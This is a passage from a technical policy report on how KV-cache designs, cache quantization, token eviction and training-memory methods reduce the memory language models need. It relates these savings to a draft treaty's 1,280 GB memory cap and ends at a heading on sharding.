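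Taken literally, the second step would be very wasteful, because the chip would have to expand the latent vector of every earlier token each time it produced a new one. The absorption trick, which *TPLA* (2025) describes, avoids this by changing the order of the multiplications. Suppose the latent vector is a single number c and the up-projection turns it into the key (2c, 3c). With a query of (1, 4), the score is 1 × 2c + 4 × 3c = 14c. The chip can work out the 14 once, from the query and the up-projection, and multiply it by the c of each earlier token without ever writing out a key. In general:

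> query · (up-projection × latent) = (up-projection, transposed × query) · latent

The same reordering works for values. The chip first averages the latent vectors, then expands the result with a matrix that combines the value up-projection and the head's output matrix.

Most language models mark word order by rotating each query and key through an angle set by the token's position, so that scores reflect the distance between tokens. In the example, rotation would replace the 14 with a different number for every distance, and the chip could no longer calculate it in advance. DeepSeek therefore leaves the rotation out of the latent part and adds a separate key of 64 numbers, shared by all the heads, to carry the position. The score is the sum of the two parts. The cache holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer, or 1,152 bytes at 16 bits each, as *GQLA* (2026) also calculates.

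DeepSeek-V2 has 60 layers. With full attention and 16-bit numbers, a conversation of 131,072 tokens (often written as 128K) would need:

> 32,768 numbers × 2 bytes × 60 layers × 131,072 tokens = 515 GB

With the latent design it needs:

> 576 numbers × 2 bytes × 60 layers × 131,072 tokens = 9.1 GB

The model's weights take up 472 GB at 16 bits, which leaves 808 GB under the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 GB. The last column of the table shows how many such conversations fit in that space.

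| Attention design | Numbers per token per layer | Cache for 131,072 tokens | Conversations in 808 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 128 heads | 32,768 | 515 GB | 1 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 32 GB | 25 |
| Latent | 576 | 9.1 GB | 89 |
| Multi-query | 256 | 4.0 GB | 200 |

DeepSeek-V2's cache is 98% smaller than it would be with full attention, but the paper on the model reports a 93% reduction from the company's previous model, DeepSeek 67B. That model already used grouped-query attention and stored about 389,000 bytes per token. V2 stores 69,000 bytes per token at 16 bits per number, which is 82% less, and storing its cache in about 6 bits per number brings the reduction to 93%. The comparison with the previous model is more useful to a regulator, since by 2024 no one was likely to build a large model with full attention.

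The latent design also seems to reduce model quality less than sharing does. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, reports that in DeepSeek's experiments grouped-query attention scored below full attention, while latent attention matched it and sometimes did slightly better. DeepSeek had an interest in that result, but a later comparison by researchers promoting a rival design also favored latent attention. *Virtual Head Attention* reports on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The model with latent attention averaged 49.7 on twelve benchmarks and the one with grouped-query attention averaged 47.8, although the latent cache was 44% smaller.

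Raschka has heard from colleagues that latent attention works well only above roughly 100 billion parameters. The 30-billion-parameter result is evidence against a strict threshold, though grouped-query attention may still be easier to get right in small models.

### Local windows and linear attention

The designs above still store something for every token, but a layer with a local window keeps data for only the most recent tokens, for example the last 128, so its cache stops growing once the window is full.

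Information from further back can still arrive indirectly, because each layer can carry it forward by up to one window. In theory, 40 layers with 128-token windows reach back 5,120 tokens, but the practical reach is much shorter, according to research cited in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). A model with only short windows would be of little use for questions about the beginning of a long document, so developers combine window layers with layers that can attend to the whole text.

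Linear attention keeps a summary of the entire text in a table of fixed size. For each new token, the head multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value and adds the resulting grid to the table:

> new table = old table + key × value
>
> output = query × new table

With a head dimension of 128, the table has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens, and it stays that size even for a text of a million tokens. But the head can't always separate tokens that have been added together in one table, so exact recall suffers. Newer variants such as Mamba-2 use more elaborate rules for updating the table.

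For this reason, developers mostly build hybrids. If one layer in four keeps a full cache and the others use linear attention, the cache of a long conversation shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Adding other cache-saving designs multiplies the saving. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Ling 2.5, which combines linear attention with latent attention. If one layer in four used latent attention, such a model would store an average of 144 numbers per token per layer, plus the fixed tables.

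### Merging tokens in DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's V4 models, from 2026, store one cache entry for several tokens. Each entry is a list of 512 numbers that serves as both key and value, which takes half the memory of storing the two separately. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of layer, which alternate through most of the model.

In compressed sparse attention, the model creates one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted average over those four tokens and the four before them, with weights the model calculates from the text. A small component called the indexer then scores all the entries against the current query, using shortened keys of 128 numbers, and selects the highest-scoring 1,024 in V4-Pro, the larger version, or 512 in V4-Flash. The attention heads use only the selected entries.

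Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million-token text leaves only about 8,000 entries, few enough for the heads to attend to all of them.

Both kinds of layer also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed. Recent text tends to matter most, and without this window a token could not attend to its neighbours in a block that is still incomplete.

The selection step saves bandwidth and arithmetic but no capacity. The chip has to keep every entry, because the next token may need one that this token did not. The saving in capacity comes from the merging:

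> compressed sparse layer: (512 + 128) ÷ 4 = 160 numbers per token
>
> heavily compressed layer: 512 ÷ 128 = 4 numbers per token

The previous model, V3.2, used latent attention with an indexer and stored 576 + 128 = 704 numbers per token in every layer. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, compared the two designs at 61 layers and about a million tokens, with all numbers at 16 bits. V3.2's cache takes 90 GB and V4-Pro's takes 10.3 GB, a factor of 8.7. Nearly all of V4-Pro's cache is in its 30 compressed sparse layers.

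V4 stores most of its cache at 8 bits per value, which halves the cache again. DeepSeek estimates that the result is 10% of the size of V3.2's cache and about 2% of what grouped-query attention with eight groups would need at 16 bits. V4-Pro's weights take up at least 850 GB, which leaves at most 430 GB under the draft treaty's limit. That is enough for about 80 conversations of a million tokens each, compared with one under grouped-query attention.

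Compute also fell, but by less than memory. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token, even though it uses a third more parameters per token. This is a 3.7-fold reduction in compute, compared with a 10-fold reduction in memory. For V4-Flash, the reductions are about 14-fold for memory and 10-fold for compute, but that model also uses far fewer parameters per token than V3.2. Both savings would be much smaller with short prompts, because the cache is then a minor part of the work.

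DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, also shares the cache between layers. It has 40 layers, of which the first two have only a local window. Among the other 38, just four create their own long-range entries, and the rest reuse them. Three of the four merge every two tokens into one entry, and the last keeps one entry per token, so the whole model stores 2.5 entries per token. An entry takes up 288 bytes in a 4-bit format, and its indexer key another 68:

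> 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

A million tokens then need less than 1 GB, about a quarter of V4-Flash's cache.

### What a smaller cache costs

Latent attention needs more arithmetic than the designs it replaces. After absorption, each head compares lists of 576 numbers instead of 128 and averages lists of 512. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) calculates that, with DeepSeek's dimensions, latent attention's cache is about 3.6 times smaller than that of grouped-query attention with eight groups, but its attention step takes 4.25 times as many operations.

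On an H100, most of this extra arithmetic adds no time. Grouped-query attention with these dimensions does 16 operations per byte of cache and the latent design does about 242, both below the 295 that the chip can do in the time it takes to read a byte. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed but faster memory, so it can do only about 206. Arithmetic therefore limits the latent design's attention step on that chip, and more bandwidth would not help. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) similarly concludes that in long contexts, models with latent attention tend to run short of arithmetic, while most others run short of bandwidth. Such models are therefore restrained less by limits on memory bandwidth and more by limits on arithmetic speed.

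The latent cache is also harder to split across chips. If an operator divides the 128 heads among eight chips, a model with eight key-value groups stores one group on each chip, or 256 numbers per token per layer. With latent attention, every head needs the whole latent vector, so each chip has to store all 576 numbers. Latent attention therefore takes more than twice as much memory per chip in this setup, although it saves memory on a single chip, and the duplicates would count towards a cap on a cluster's total memory.

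*TPLA* and *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* propose designs that avoid this by dividing the latent vector itself among the chips. Operators can also assign different users to different chips, as vLLM suggests for V4-Pro on eight Nvidia B200s. Each chip then holds only its own users' caches, but it needs its own copy of the attention weights.

Merging tokens makes splitting even more awkward. When DeepSeek trains V4 on long texts, it spreads each text over several chips, and a block of tokens can be split between two of them. Each chip must first send its last few uncompressed entries to its neighbour, and then all the chips exchange their compressed entries.

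These designs also complicate the software that runs the model. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, uses a small program to predict several tokens ahead and the large model to check them in one pass. Some versions check several alternative continuations at once. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains that this is difficult with V4, because a compressed entry is valid only for the exact sequence of tokens that went into it. The extra work takes engineering time, but an open-source project such as vLLM does it once for everybody.

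A more serious risk is that the model fails to find something in the text. An average over 128 tokens can't preserve every detail, and the indexer may skip the entry that matters. On MRCR, a test of retrieval from long conversations, V4's performance is stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly declines beyond that. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scores 83.5, compared with 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Compression is unlikely to have severely damaged V4-Pro's retrieval, since it beat one of the two leading commercial models of the time, but these scores don't show how much better it would have done with a full cache.

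Results from V4.1-Flash hint that further compression may be starting to hurt performance. The model has almost twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, and before fine-tuning it scores 5.8 points higher on the exam MMLU-Pro and 9.9 points higher on the coding test HumanEval. But it gains only half a point on LongBench-V2, which tests understanding of long texts. This is only one benchmark, and the two models also differ in their training data. DeepSeek found no systematic loss of ability in its own tests but warns that selection errors could still cause failures in cases it did not test.

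### How long a new design takes to spread

An operator can quantize an existing model in hours or days, but normally can't adopt a new attention design until the next model, because the matrices that compress the cache are learned during training.

DeepSeek introduced latent attention in May 2024, and other developers were slow to adopt it. Among the later adopters Sebastian Raschka lists, Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 and GLM-5 in early 2026, one to two years after DeepSeek introduced the method. The Indian company Sarvam used it in its 105-billion-parameter model but kept grouped-query attention in its 30-billion-parameter one. Anyone setting a memory cap could have read about the saving at least a year before most of these models had it.

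Converting finished models may shorten the delay. *MLAfication* (2026) tests methods that convert models from full or grouped-query attention to latent attention with a little more training. In one comparison, an earlier method called TransMLA cut SmolLM's cache by 81% with 700 million tokens of further training. SmolLM has 1.7 billion parameters and was originally trained on a trillion tokens. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 62.9 to 59.9, but about half of that drop also occurred when the researchers trained the model further without converting it. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well conversion would work on the trillion-parameter models that a memory cap is mainly meant to restrict.

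## Experiments that compress the attention cache of an existing model

An operator can shrink the key-value (KV) cache of an existing model by changing only the software that runs it, whereas a new attention design normally requires a new model. Most methods quantize the cache to 8, 4 or 2 bits per number. Others delete the entries for tokens that seem to matter little to the model's output, or compress the cache without losing any information.

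Researchers have published far more of these methods than operators can easily use. *TurboQuant* (2026), an issue of the newsletter The Weekly Kaitchup, puts the number published at well over 100, but the main version of vLLM supported only 8-bit caches at the time.

### Choosing which numbers to round together

A program can spend hours rounding a model's weights, but new cache entries arrive with every token, so careful methods such as GPTQ are too slow. The program instead rounds each group of numbers with a shared scale, as in simple weight quantization, but it also stores the smallest number in the group and spaces the levels evenly from there up to the largest:

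> scale = (largest − smallest) ÷ (2^bits − 1)

Two bits allow only four levels, so the rounding error depends heavily on which numbers share a group. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *KIVI*, found that keys have a few channels (fixed positions in the list) whose numbers are always large. Suppose one channel is always near 8 and the others lie between −0.3 and 0.3. Grouping all the numbers of one token puts the levels about 2.8 apart, so all the small numbers round to the same value. Grouping each channel's numbers across many tokens puts the levels in the small channels only 0.2 apart. KIVI therefore groups the numbers in keys by channel before rounding them.

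Values have no such outliers. KIVI rounds them by token because a head's output is a weighted average of values, in which a few tokens usually have most of the weight. Rounding by token prevents less important tokens from adding to the rounding errors of those few. With the cache rounded this way to 2 bits, Llama-2-13B scored 63.5 on the question-answering test CoQA, compared with 66.4 at 16 bits. It scored 52.9 when the researchers rounded both keys and values by token, and below 3 whenever they rounded values by channel.

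KIVI has to collect 32 tokens before it can round a channel, so it keeps up to 128 recent tokens at 16 bits. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it cut peak memory, including the weights, by a factor of 2.6. That left room to serve up to four times as many requests at once and raised throughput, the total tokens per second for all users, by a factor of 2.35 to 3.47.

### How TurboQuant works

TurboQuant, a method from Google and New York University, reshapes the numbers before rounding them. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, describe three steps:

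1. The program records the length of a key or value vector, scales it to length 1, and applies a random rotation. This spreads outliers over the whole vector, so that the numbers follow nearly the same bell curve whatever the vector looked like before.
2. Since the curve is known in advance, the program rounds each number to a fixed set of levels. For a vector of d numbers and 2 bits, the levels are ±0.453/√d and ±1.51/√d. This requires neither sample text nor a separate scale for each small block.
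3. Rounding makes attention scores too small on average. With one bit per number, they come out at 2/π, or 64%, of their true size. The program therefore sets one bit aside for a correction: it multiplies the rounding error by a random matrix and stores the sign of each result. These signs, together with the length of the error, make the scores correct on average.

A 3-bit version uses 2 bits for rounding and 1 for the correction. Zandieh and colleagues prove that the rounding error is within a factor of about 2.7 of the theoretical minimum. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.06 with a 3.5-bit cache, the same as with 16 bits, and 49.44 with 2.5 bits.

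*WUSH-KV* (Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that practical versions, including vLLM's, leave out the correction because it does harm. The random signs remove the average error but add noise to each score. In the TurboQuant experiments, the uncorrected version estimated scores better once it had enough bits.

### The dispute over TurboQuant and RaBitQ

The researchers who developed RaBitQ, a 2024 method, accuse the TurboQuant paper of obscuring that both methods begin with a random rotation. Majid Daliri, TurboQuant's second author, replied that TurboQuant does not build on RaBitQ and that random rotation is a standard technique that predates both, according to Machine Heart's *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct*.

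In the TurboQuant paper's speed comparison, RaBitQ took 2,268 seconds to process data that TurboQuant handled in 0.0013 seconds. Critics object that RaBitQ ran on a single core of an ordinary processor while TurboQuant ran on an Nvidia A100. The paper mentions that RaBitQ had no version that could use such a chip. *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant* finds real differences between the methods but also documents problems reproducing TurboQuant's results.

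Some older methods may be more accurate than TurboQuant. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026), which argues for the rival method EDEN, reports that EDEN with 2 bits beats the corrected TurboQuant with 3. *VQ-bench* (2026) compares 14 methods on the kind of data used in text search and finds EDEN and an extended RaBitQ the most consistent, with TurboQuant somewhat behind. A regulator setting a memory cap should therefore not assume that TurboQuant is the best method available to operators.

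### Saving memory without gaining speed

Kurtić, Goin and Marques, in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, compared vLLM's version of TurboQuant with a plain 8-bit cache on models of 30 billion to over 200 billion parameters. The 8-bit cache doubled capacity with almost no loss of accuracy or speed. Four-bit TurboQuant raised capacity by up to 3.4 times. But in tests with fixed batches of prompts, all versions of TurboQuant had 66% to 80% of the throughput of a 16-bit cache.

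TurboQuant lost speed because the chip had to convert the compressed numbers back to 16 bits before using them. With the 8-bit format, the chip can do the attention arithmetic directly in 8 bits, as Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues describe in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*.

The extra capacity did help when memory ran out. When many requests for a 70-billion-parameter model arrived at once on four H100s, the slowest 1% took about 17 seconds to return their first token with a 16-bit cache. TurboQuant cut that to less than 3.5 seconds, but the 8-bit cache did better, at 1.3 seconds.

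*EchoKV* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a method that compresses the cache and rebuilds it when needed. With this method, an 80 GB A100 could handle eight prompts of 32,000 tokens at once, which exceeded its memory without compression, but it took nearly half a second to generate each new token.

*UltraQuant* (Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the slowdown on AMD's MI355X chips. It rotates the keys and values and stores them in MXFP4, a 4.25-bit format that developers also use for weights and that the chip can multiply without converting first. Its throughput was 1.38 times that of a 16-bit cache, about the same as with 8 bits. The gain came from serving more users together, so each user still waited 1.4 times as long per token, compared with 5.56 times as long with stock TurboQuant.

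Measured capacity rose by a factor of 3.2 to 3.4. Storing the whole cache at 4.25 bits per number instead of 16 would give a factor of 3.8, but UltraQuant leaves the cache of the first two and last two layers at 16 bits. In a model with 62 layers, that raises the average to 5.0 bits per number and lowers the saving to a factor of 3.2.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on models from two other companies and counted the requests that got their first token within 120 seconds. UltraQuant met this deadline for 2.71 times as many requests as a 16-bit cache on MiniMax M2.5 and 4.38 times as many on Qwen3-235B. The 4.38-fold gain exceeds the memory saving because the compressed cache had room for earlier parts of a session, which the chip otherwise had to process again. Total output rose much less, by a factor of 1.29 on MiniMax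 M2.5 and 1.53 on Qwen3-235B.

### Two bits and below

At 2 bits, the rotation that helps TurboQuant can also increase the error. A Hadamard transform turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 2, 2, 2), which is easy to round, but it also turns (2, 2, 2, 2) into (4, 0, 0, 0). In *FlagRot*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided keys into pieces of 32 numbers and found that rotation increased the error in about two thirds of the flattest tenth of the pieces, but in only one in six of the spikiest tenth.

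FlagRot tries each piece both ways and keeps the version that changes attention less. It records the choice in the sign bit of the block's scale, which is otherwise unused because scales are always positive. When the chip reads the cache, it rotates the query to match instead of rotating the keys back.

FlagRot needs 80 bytes instead of 512 for each token and key-value head, a saving of 6.4 times. The saving is less than the 8 times that 2-bit values alone would give, because the scales and minimums raise the average to 2.5 bits per value. Storing them less compactly, as KIVI does, raises the average to 3 bits and reduces the saving to 5.3 times.

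*Dual-QK* (Whang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reduces both the size of the cache and how much of it the chip reads. If a program halves one channel of every key and doubles the same channel of every query, the attention scores stay the same. Dual-QK uses a more general version of this trick to make the keys flat, which makes them easy to round, and to concentrate the queries in a few large channels. For each new token, the chip can then skip the 40% of key channels where the query is smallest. At 128,000 tokens, the cache is 6.8 times smaller and the chip reads an estimated 8.3 times less data. Throughput rises less, by up to 3.75 times, because the chip still has to read the weights and do the arithmetic.

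The table compares these savings with the gains in throughput. The tests used different models, chips and workloads, so the last column is not a ranking.

| Cache | Saving implied by bits | Saving with overheads | Throughput against 16 bits | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2× | 2× | about 1× to 2.6× | Kurtić and colleagues |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit | 4× | up to 3.4× | about 0.75× | Kurtić and colleagues |
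| UltraQuant, 4-bit | 4× | 3.2× to 3.4× | 1.38× | Chakrabarti and colleagues |
| KIVI, 2-bit | 8× | about 5.3× | 2.35× to 3.47× | Liu and colleagues |
| Dual-QK, 2-bit | 8× | 6.8× | up to 3.75× | Whang and colleagues |

Under the draft treaty's 1,280 GB limit, the 70-billion-parameter model with eight key-value groups and 16-bit weights can serve 34 conversations of 100,000 tokens at once with a 16-bit cache and 69 with an 8-bit cache. A 4-bit cache that is in practice 3.3 times smaller than the 16-bit one allows about 115, and a 2.5-bit cache allows 222.

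In *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration*, Dzikanyanga, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with its attention cache compressed. They used RULER, a set of tasks that involve finding and tracking information in long texts. Accuracy was 84.2% with a 16-bit cache, 83.7% with 4 bits, 81.4% with 2 bits and 47.8% with 1 bit.

They traced the collapse to a change in the ranking of likely next tokens, in which the right token often remained among the top candidates but was no longer first. Their fix, DGAP, uses one small trained program to detect risky steps and another to adjust the scores of the top candidates. It brought accuracy back to 83.2% and slowed generation by only 6%.

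Such a complete recovery is surprising because DGAP uses only the model's output scores and cannot restore anything missing from the cache. The result needs independent confirmation, especially on very long texts. In the FlagRot tests, the same model scored only 73.7 on RULER at 128,000 tokens with a 16-bit cache, so Dzikanyanga and colleagues probably used shorter texts, on which compression does less damage.

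### Losses that average scores hide

Compressing the cache hurts long-context retrieval and long reasoning more than typical benchmark averages suggest. With FlagRot's 2.5-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 1.5 points on LongBench but 8.4 on RULER at 128,000 tokens. With a KIVI cache of the same size, it lost 2.3 and 11.4 points.

Kurtić and colleagues found the same pattern with TurboQuant. On MRCR, which tests retrieval from long conversations, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.8% with a 16-bit cache, 42.3% with 4 bits and 31.2% with 3 bits. Most of the loss occurred between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

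Compression can make reasoning models less accurate even when the prompt is short, because they generate thousands of tokens and repeatedly read from the compressed cache as they do so. Three-bit TurboQuant lowered the scores of the reasoning version of the same Qwen model by about 20 points on hard mathematics and coding tests, but by only about 4 on the easier MATH-500. The scores of MiniMax M2.7, which has over 200 billion parameters, fell by up to 8 points, so greater size seems to help but does not eliminate the loss.

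Compression can reduce accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. In Dual-QK's tests, Qwen3-8B lost only 0.4 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 1.4 on MATH-500. But its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 53.3% on the competition mathematics of AIME25, and from 50.2% to 36.2% on the coding test LiveCodeBench.

Even the average score on a long-context test can hide a poor result on a single task. *LoopKV* (2026) describes a compression method for models that run the same layers several times. With this method, the average score on RULER did not change significantly, but the score for following a variable's value through a text fell by 21 points.

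Four-bit caches preserve accuracy better, but not in every test. With UltraQuant, MiniMax M2.5 solved 59 of 100 programming tasks, compared with 62 at 16 bits, and Qwen3-235B solved 24, compared with 28. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. On four RULER tasks, MiniMax's average score fell from 74 to 67, while a different Qwen model's score did not fall.

### Deleting tokens

Eviction deletes the keys and values of tokens that received little attention, instead of rounding those of every token. *PAIR* (Park, Park and Xia, 2026) explains that H2O and SnapKV choose which tokens to keep by the attention they have received so far, while PyramidKV also gives some layers more memory than others. But a later question may depend on a deleted token. KVzip tries to avoid this by keeping tokens that should be useful whatever the question.

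Deleting a small part of the cache does almost no harm. In *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), removing 10% of the cache lowered the LongBench average from 49.79 to between 48.33 and 49.76, depending on the method. But removing 10% makes the cache only 1.1 times smaller.

Keeping just 10% of the cache is much riskier. In a comparison in *RefineKV* (2026), a model using SnapKV at this level answered questions about documents almost as well as it did with the full cache, but its score fell from 90 to 35 on one recall task and from 15.5 to 3.3 on sorting search results by relevance. On another mix of tests, in *ReFreeKV* (2025), average performance with SnapKV fell by 14% when it kept half the cache and by 20% when it kept a fifth.

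The gain in speed also levels off once the cache is no longer the main limit. *KV-Compress* (2024) reports that making the cache 32 times smaller multiplied throughput by 4.93, and making it 64 times smaller multiplied throughput by only 5.18.

### Compression without any loss

Lossless coding gives common values short codes and rare ones long codes, as a zip file does, and the chip can restore every number exactly. A 16-bit cache contains only about 11 bits of information per number, according to Inference blog's *Speculative KV coding* (2026), so ordinary lossless coding can shrink it by about 30%. *LoomKV* (2026) cites a program that shrinks the cache by a factor of 1.51, or about 34%.

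Quantization removes most of the redundancy that lossless coding could exploit. Zandieh and colleagues calculated that lossless coding would shrink TurboQuant's 4-bit numbers by only about 5%, and left this step out to keep the method simple and fast.

Speculative KV coding saves more by predicting the cache. The model's weights and the text fully determine every number in it, so a smaller model reading the same text can estimate each one and how uncertain the estimate is. The program then needs to store only:

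> bits for a number = −log₂(probability that the predictor gave to its true value)

If the predictor gives the correct value a probability of one quarter, storing that value takes 2 bits. The blog reports a cache up to about 4 times smaller than an 8-bit cache, or 8 times smaller than a 16-bit one.

The method requires extra computing because the chip must run the predictor both to compress the cache and to restore it. It therefore suits a cache that sits idle between a user's messages better than one the chip must read for every new token. In the extreme case, an operator can delete an idle cache, keep only the text, and have the model recompute the cache later.

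### Why these savings do not multiply with latent attention

In the previous section's DeepSeek-V2 example, latent attention made the cache 57 times smaller than it would be with full attention. Latent attention and FlagRot overlap, so multiplying 57 by FlagRot's 6.4, which gives more than 360, would overstate their combined saving.

Developers of efficient attention designs have often quantized the cache already. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its cache at 8 bits per number, and V4.1-Flash stores its main entries at 4.5 bits per number. Going from 4.5 bits to 2.5 would shrink those entries by a further factor of 1.8.

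Latent attention also leaves less redundancy to remove. Because the same 512 numbers act as both key and value, an operator cannot round keys by channel and values by token, as KIVI does. Software can also be an obstacle. When Kurtić and colleagues ran their tests, vLLM's TurboQuant did not support models with local windows or hybrid attention.

The gain in speed is smaller too. Arithmetic already limits the speed of latent attention on an H200 with a 16-bit cache. At 4.25 bits per number, each byte of cache would need about 900 operations instead of 242. The chip could hold more conversations, but attention would run no faster unless the chip also did the arithmetic in fewer bits.

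In Google's Gemma 4, two ways of shrinking the cache can conflict. Some of the model's layers derive the key and the value from the same numbers, so an operator can store those numbers once. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) reports that this makes a 16-bit cache 1.34 to 1.40 times smaller. With an 8-bit cache at vLLM's default settings, however, storing them once caused too much error. A more careful 8-bit version came close to the usual accuracy in calculations on stored data, but the researchers have not yet tested it in a running model.

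## Training experiments: recomputation, sharding and smaller optimizer states

Compressing the key-value (KV) cache saves memory only when running a model. During training, gradients, optimizer state and activations fill the memory. Developers can reduce this by recomputing activations instead of storing them, removing duplicate data from the cluster, and storing optimizer state in fewer bytes.

### Where the 16 bytes per parameter go

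Most of the methods below start from Adam, a training method from 2014, or its variant AdamW. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, give the usual breakdown when Adam runs in mixed precision, meaning a combination of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers:

| Item | Bits | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 16 | 2 |
| Gradients | 16 | 2 |
| Master weights | 32 | 4 |
| Running average of gradients | 32 | 4 |
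| Running average of squared gradients | 32 | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

Some developers keep gradients in 32 bits and don't count a separate working copy of the weights, which also comes to 16.

The master weights exist because each training step changes a weight only slightly. In the most common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again after rounding. A thousand such steps would leave the weight at 1 instead of raising it to 2. The program therefore adds the changes to the master weights, which are a 32-bit copy, and rounds them to get the working weights.

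Adam uses the two averages to decide how far to move each weight. Leaving out some small corrections, the rule is:

> average gradient = β₁ × old average + (1 − β₁) × new gradient
>
> average square = β₂ × old average + (1 − β₂) × new gradient²
>
> change to the weight = −learning rate × average gradient ÷ √(average square)

β₁ and β₂ are constants a little below 1. If a weight's gradient is always 0.01, the division gives 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1, a full step. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the average gradient stays near 0 and the weight hardly moves.

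Training also needs memory for activations, beyond the 16 bytes per parameter. GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 24 GB for everything in the table, including 3 GB for its 16-bit weights. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that training it on 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens at once takes another 60 GB for activations.

### Storing checkpoints and recomputing the rest

A training step runs forward through the layers to make predictions, then backward from the last layer to the first to compute the gradients. The program normally keeps each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer.

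Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, divided the layers into segments and kept only the activations at the boundaries, called checkpoints. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the program runs that segment forward again from its checkpoint, uses the rebuilt activations, and discards them. With n equal layers in k segments, it has to hold:

> stored layers = k checkpoints + n ÷ k layers in the current segment

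The total is smallest when k is the square root of n, which gives 2√n. A 100-layer network then stores 20 layers' worth of activations instead of 100. In experiments, the method cut the memory needed to train a 1,000-layer image-recognition network from 48 GB to 7 GB.

Checkpointing adds about one extra forward pass to each training step. Since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, this increases the arithmetic per step by about a third. Checkpointing within segments can save more memory but requires further forward passes.

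Developers of language models usually checkpoint the input of every layer instead of spacing checkpoints by the square-root rule. That rule assumes that a checkpoint is as large as the activations it replaces, but the input of a language model's layer is small compared with the many activations inside the layer. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) calls this practice full recomputation and reports that it made training steps 30% to 40% longer.

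### Recomputing only what is cheap

Korthikanti and colleagues worked out how many bytes of activations a layer needs at 16 bits:

> activation bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s ÷ h)

Here s is the number of tokens in a text, b the number of texts, h the length of the internal list for each token, and a the number of attention heads. The last term comes from attention, where each head compares every token with every other, so a layer has a × s² attention shares per text. The program keeps the shares (2 bytes each), a copy (2 bytes each) with some of them randomly set to zero, a common training technique at the time, and a record of which ones it zeroed (1 byte each). The total is 5 bytes per share.

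For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and texts of 2,048 tokens, the attention term is 80, compared with 34 for everything else. Selective recomputation discards only the attention results, which take up 70% of the space but need little arithmetic to rebuild. The table applies the formula to all 96 layers of GPT-3 for a single text.

| What the program stores | Activations for one text | Extra arithmetic |
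|---|---|---|
| Everything | 275 GB | none |
| Everything except the attention results | 82 GB | 2.7% |
| Layer inputs only | 4.8 GB, plus 2.9 GB for the layer it is rebuilding | about 33% |

The attention term grows with the length of the text, and at 8,192 tokens it would be 320. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids storing the full table of shares. The chip works through the table in small tiles inside the processor's own memory, keeps running totals, and recomputes the tiles in the backward pass. Activation memory therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

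In recent large training runs, developers have chosen which individual operations to recompute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter model by recomputing the keys and values that the model expands from its latent vectors, along with some rescaling steps that take little compute. DeepSeek also stored many of the remaining activations in 8 bits. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar choice, made after full recomputation had slowed early tests by several tens of percent.

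DeepSeek has since made it easier to choose what to recompute. In the training software for *DeepSeek-V4*, a developer marks individual sets of numbers for recomputation, and the program finds the smallest calculation that restores each one. With earlier tools, developers had to either recompute whole modules or write the backward pass by hand.

### Training without stored activations

A reversible model needs no checkpoints between layers, because the program can calculate each layer's input from its output. In one simple design, each layer adds a change to the state from two layers back:

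> next state = previous state + change(current state)
>
> previous state = next state − change(current state)

From the last two states, the program can use the second line to calculate the state before them, and repeat this back to the start of the model. Memory for activations then no longer grows with the number of layers. The program still has to calculate every change again, so this takes about as much arithmetic as full recomputation.

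*Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents reversible language models and a method for converting existing models. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes the largest example here, a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters trained on a single eight-chip machine.

Reversible designs weaken a memory cap only slightly more than checkpoints already do. Full recomputation reduces GPT-3's activations to under 8 GB per text, while its weights, gradients and optimizer state take 2,800 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. Reversible designs matter more for models with many layers and for very long texts.

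### Sharding the training state

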